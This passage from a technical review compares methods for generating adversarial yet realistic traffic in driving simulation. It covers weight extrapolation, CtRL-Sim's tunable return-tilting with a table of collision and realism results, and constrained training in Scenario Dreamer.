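Adding half of Δ_adv to the adversarial expert pushes it further in the direction it moved during training. Setting λ to 1.5 does the same but also subtracts half of Δ_real, which removes part of what the realism expert learned. This may be why that method breaks down sooner.

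Some of the extrapolated models had higher rewards and lower penalties than the averaged models, so those averaged models were not on the true Pareto front. The method does not keep extrapolated models close to the reference model, so a larger step could undo the realism that the KL penalty had preserved.

### Asking one model for a particular return

*CtRL-Sim* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2024) offers a reward-based alternative that needs only one model. It replays Waymo scenes in a physics simulator and gives each vehicle separate rewards for reaching its goal, avoiding other vehicles and staying off the road edge. The model first predicts the return a vehicle will collect from now on for each reward, then predicts an action that fits those returns. Training is supervised, on recorded actions and their returns, so it needs no policy gradient or repeated sampling from the model.

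At test time, a user tilts the predicted distribution of each return G:

tilted p(G) ∝ p(G) · exp(κG).

A positive κ favours high returns, and a negative κ favours low ones. This weighting has the same form as the KL-penalised optimum, with κ in place of 1/β, but it applies to predicted returns instead of complete trajectories. Each reward has its own κ, so a user can ask for a car that tends to collide but still stays on the road. The car reacts to the ego vehicle as the scene unfolds, whereas SAGE's adversary follows a trajectory fixed in advance.

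The model can only carry out such a request if it has learned how. Rowe and colleagues tested CtRL-Sim as an adversary in 1,000 scenes against a planner that was also a version of CtRL-Sim. They also fine-tuned the adversary on 3,500 scenes from CAT, which took 30 minutes on one graphics card. The last column shows how much the adversary's motion differs from recorded traffic. Lower values are more realistic.

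| Adversary | κ for collisions | Collisions with planner | Distance from real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CtRL-Sim | +10 | 8.7% | 10.3 |
| CtRL-Sim | −10 | 10.0% | 10.8 |
| CtRL-Sim, fine-tuned | +50 | 12.8% | 15.6 |
| CtRL-Sim, fine-tuned | +10 | 18.5% | 12.6 |
| CtRL-Sim, fine-tuned | −10 | 33.8% | 17.4 |
| CAT | – | 61.4% | 18.7 |

Before fine-tuning, tilting hardly changed the collision rate, probably because recorded traffic contains so few collisions. After fine-tuning, the same change in κ shifted the rate by 15 points. At the most aggressive setting tested, the fine-tuned model was nearly as far from real traffic as CAT but caused little more than half as many collisions. Even at a κ of +50, it caused more collisions than the original model, so tilting did not fully reverse the effect of fine-tuning.

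Unlike SAGE's user weight, κ does not set how much danger is worth a given loss of realism. It also has no natural limits, and a very large value can reduce realism. Raising κ from +10 to +50 reduced collisions but made the fine-tuned model's behaviour less like real traffic.

In a related method from the language-model results above, the model receives the desired scores in its prompt. This method had the best hypervolume for summaries and the worst for the other two pairs of goals. In all three, it followed the requested balance less reliably than the averaged mixed-goal experts. Conditioning may therefore work much better on some tasks than on others. No published test compares conditioning with parameter averaging on the same motion model.

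Girgis (2026), in *Toward Multi-Agent Data-Driven Interactive Autonomous Vehicles*, describes Scenario Dreamer, which extends CtRL-Sim by generating new road layouts and starting positions for the vehicles it drives. To balance goals, the thesis uses constrained training, including Constrained GRPO. This method requires the developer to choose the permitted violation rates before training, whereas users can change a car's destination in RLFTSim, or its κ in CtRL-Sim, for every scene.
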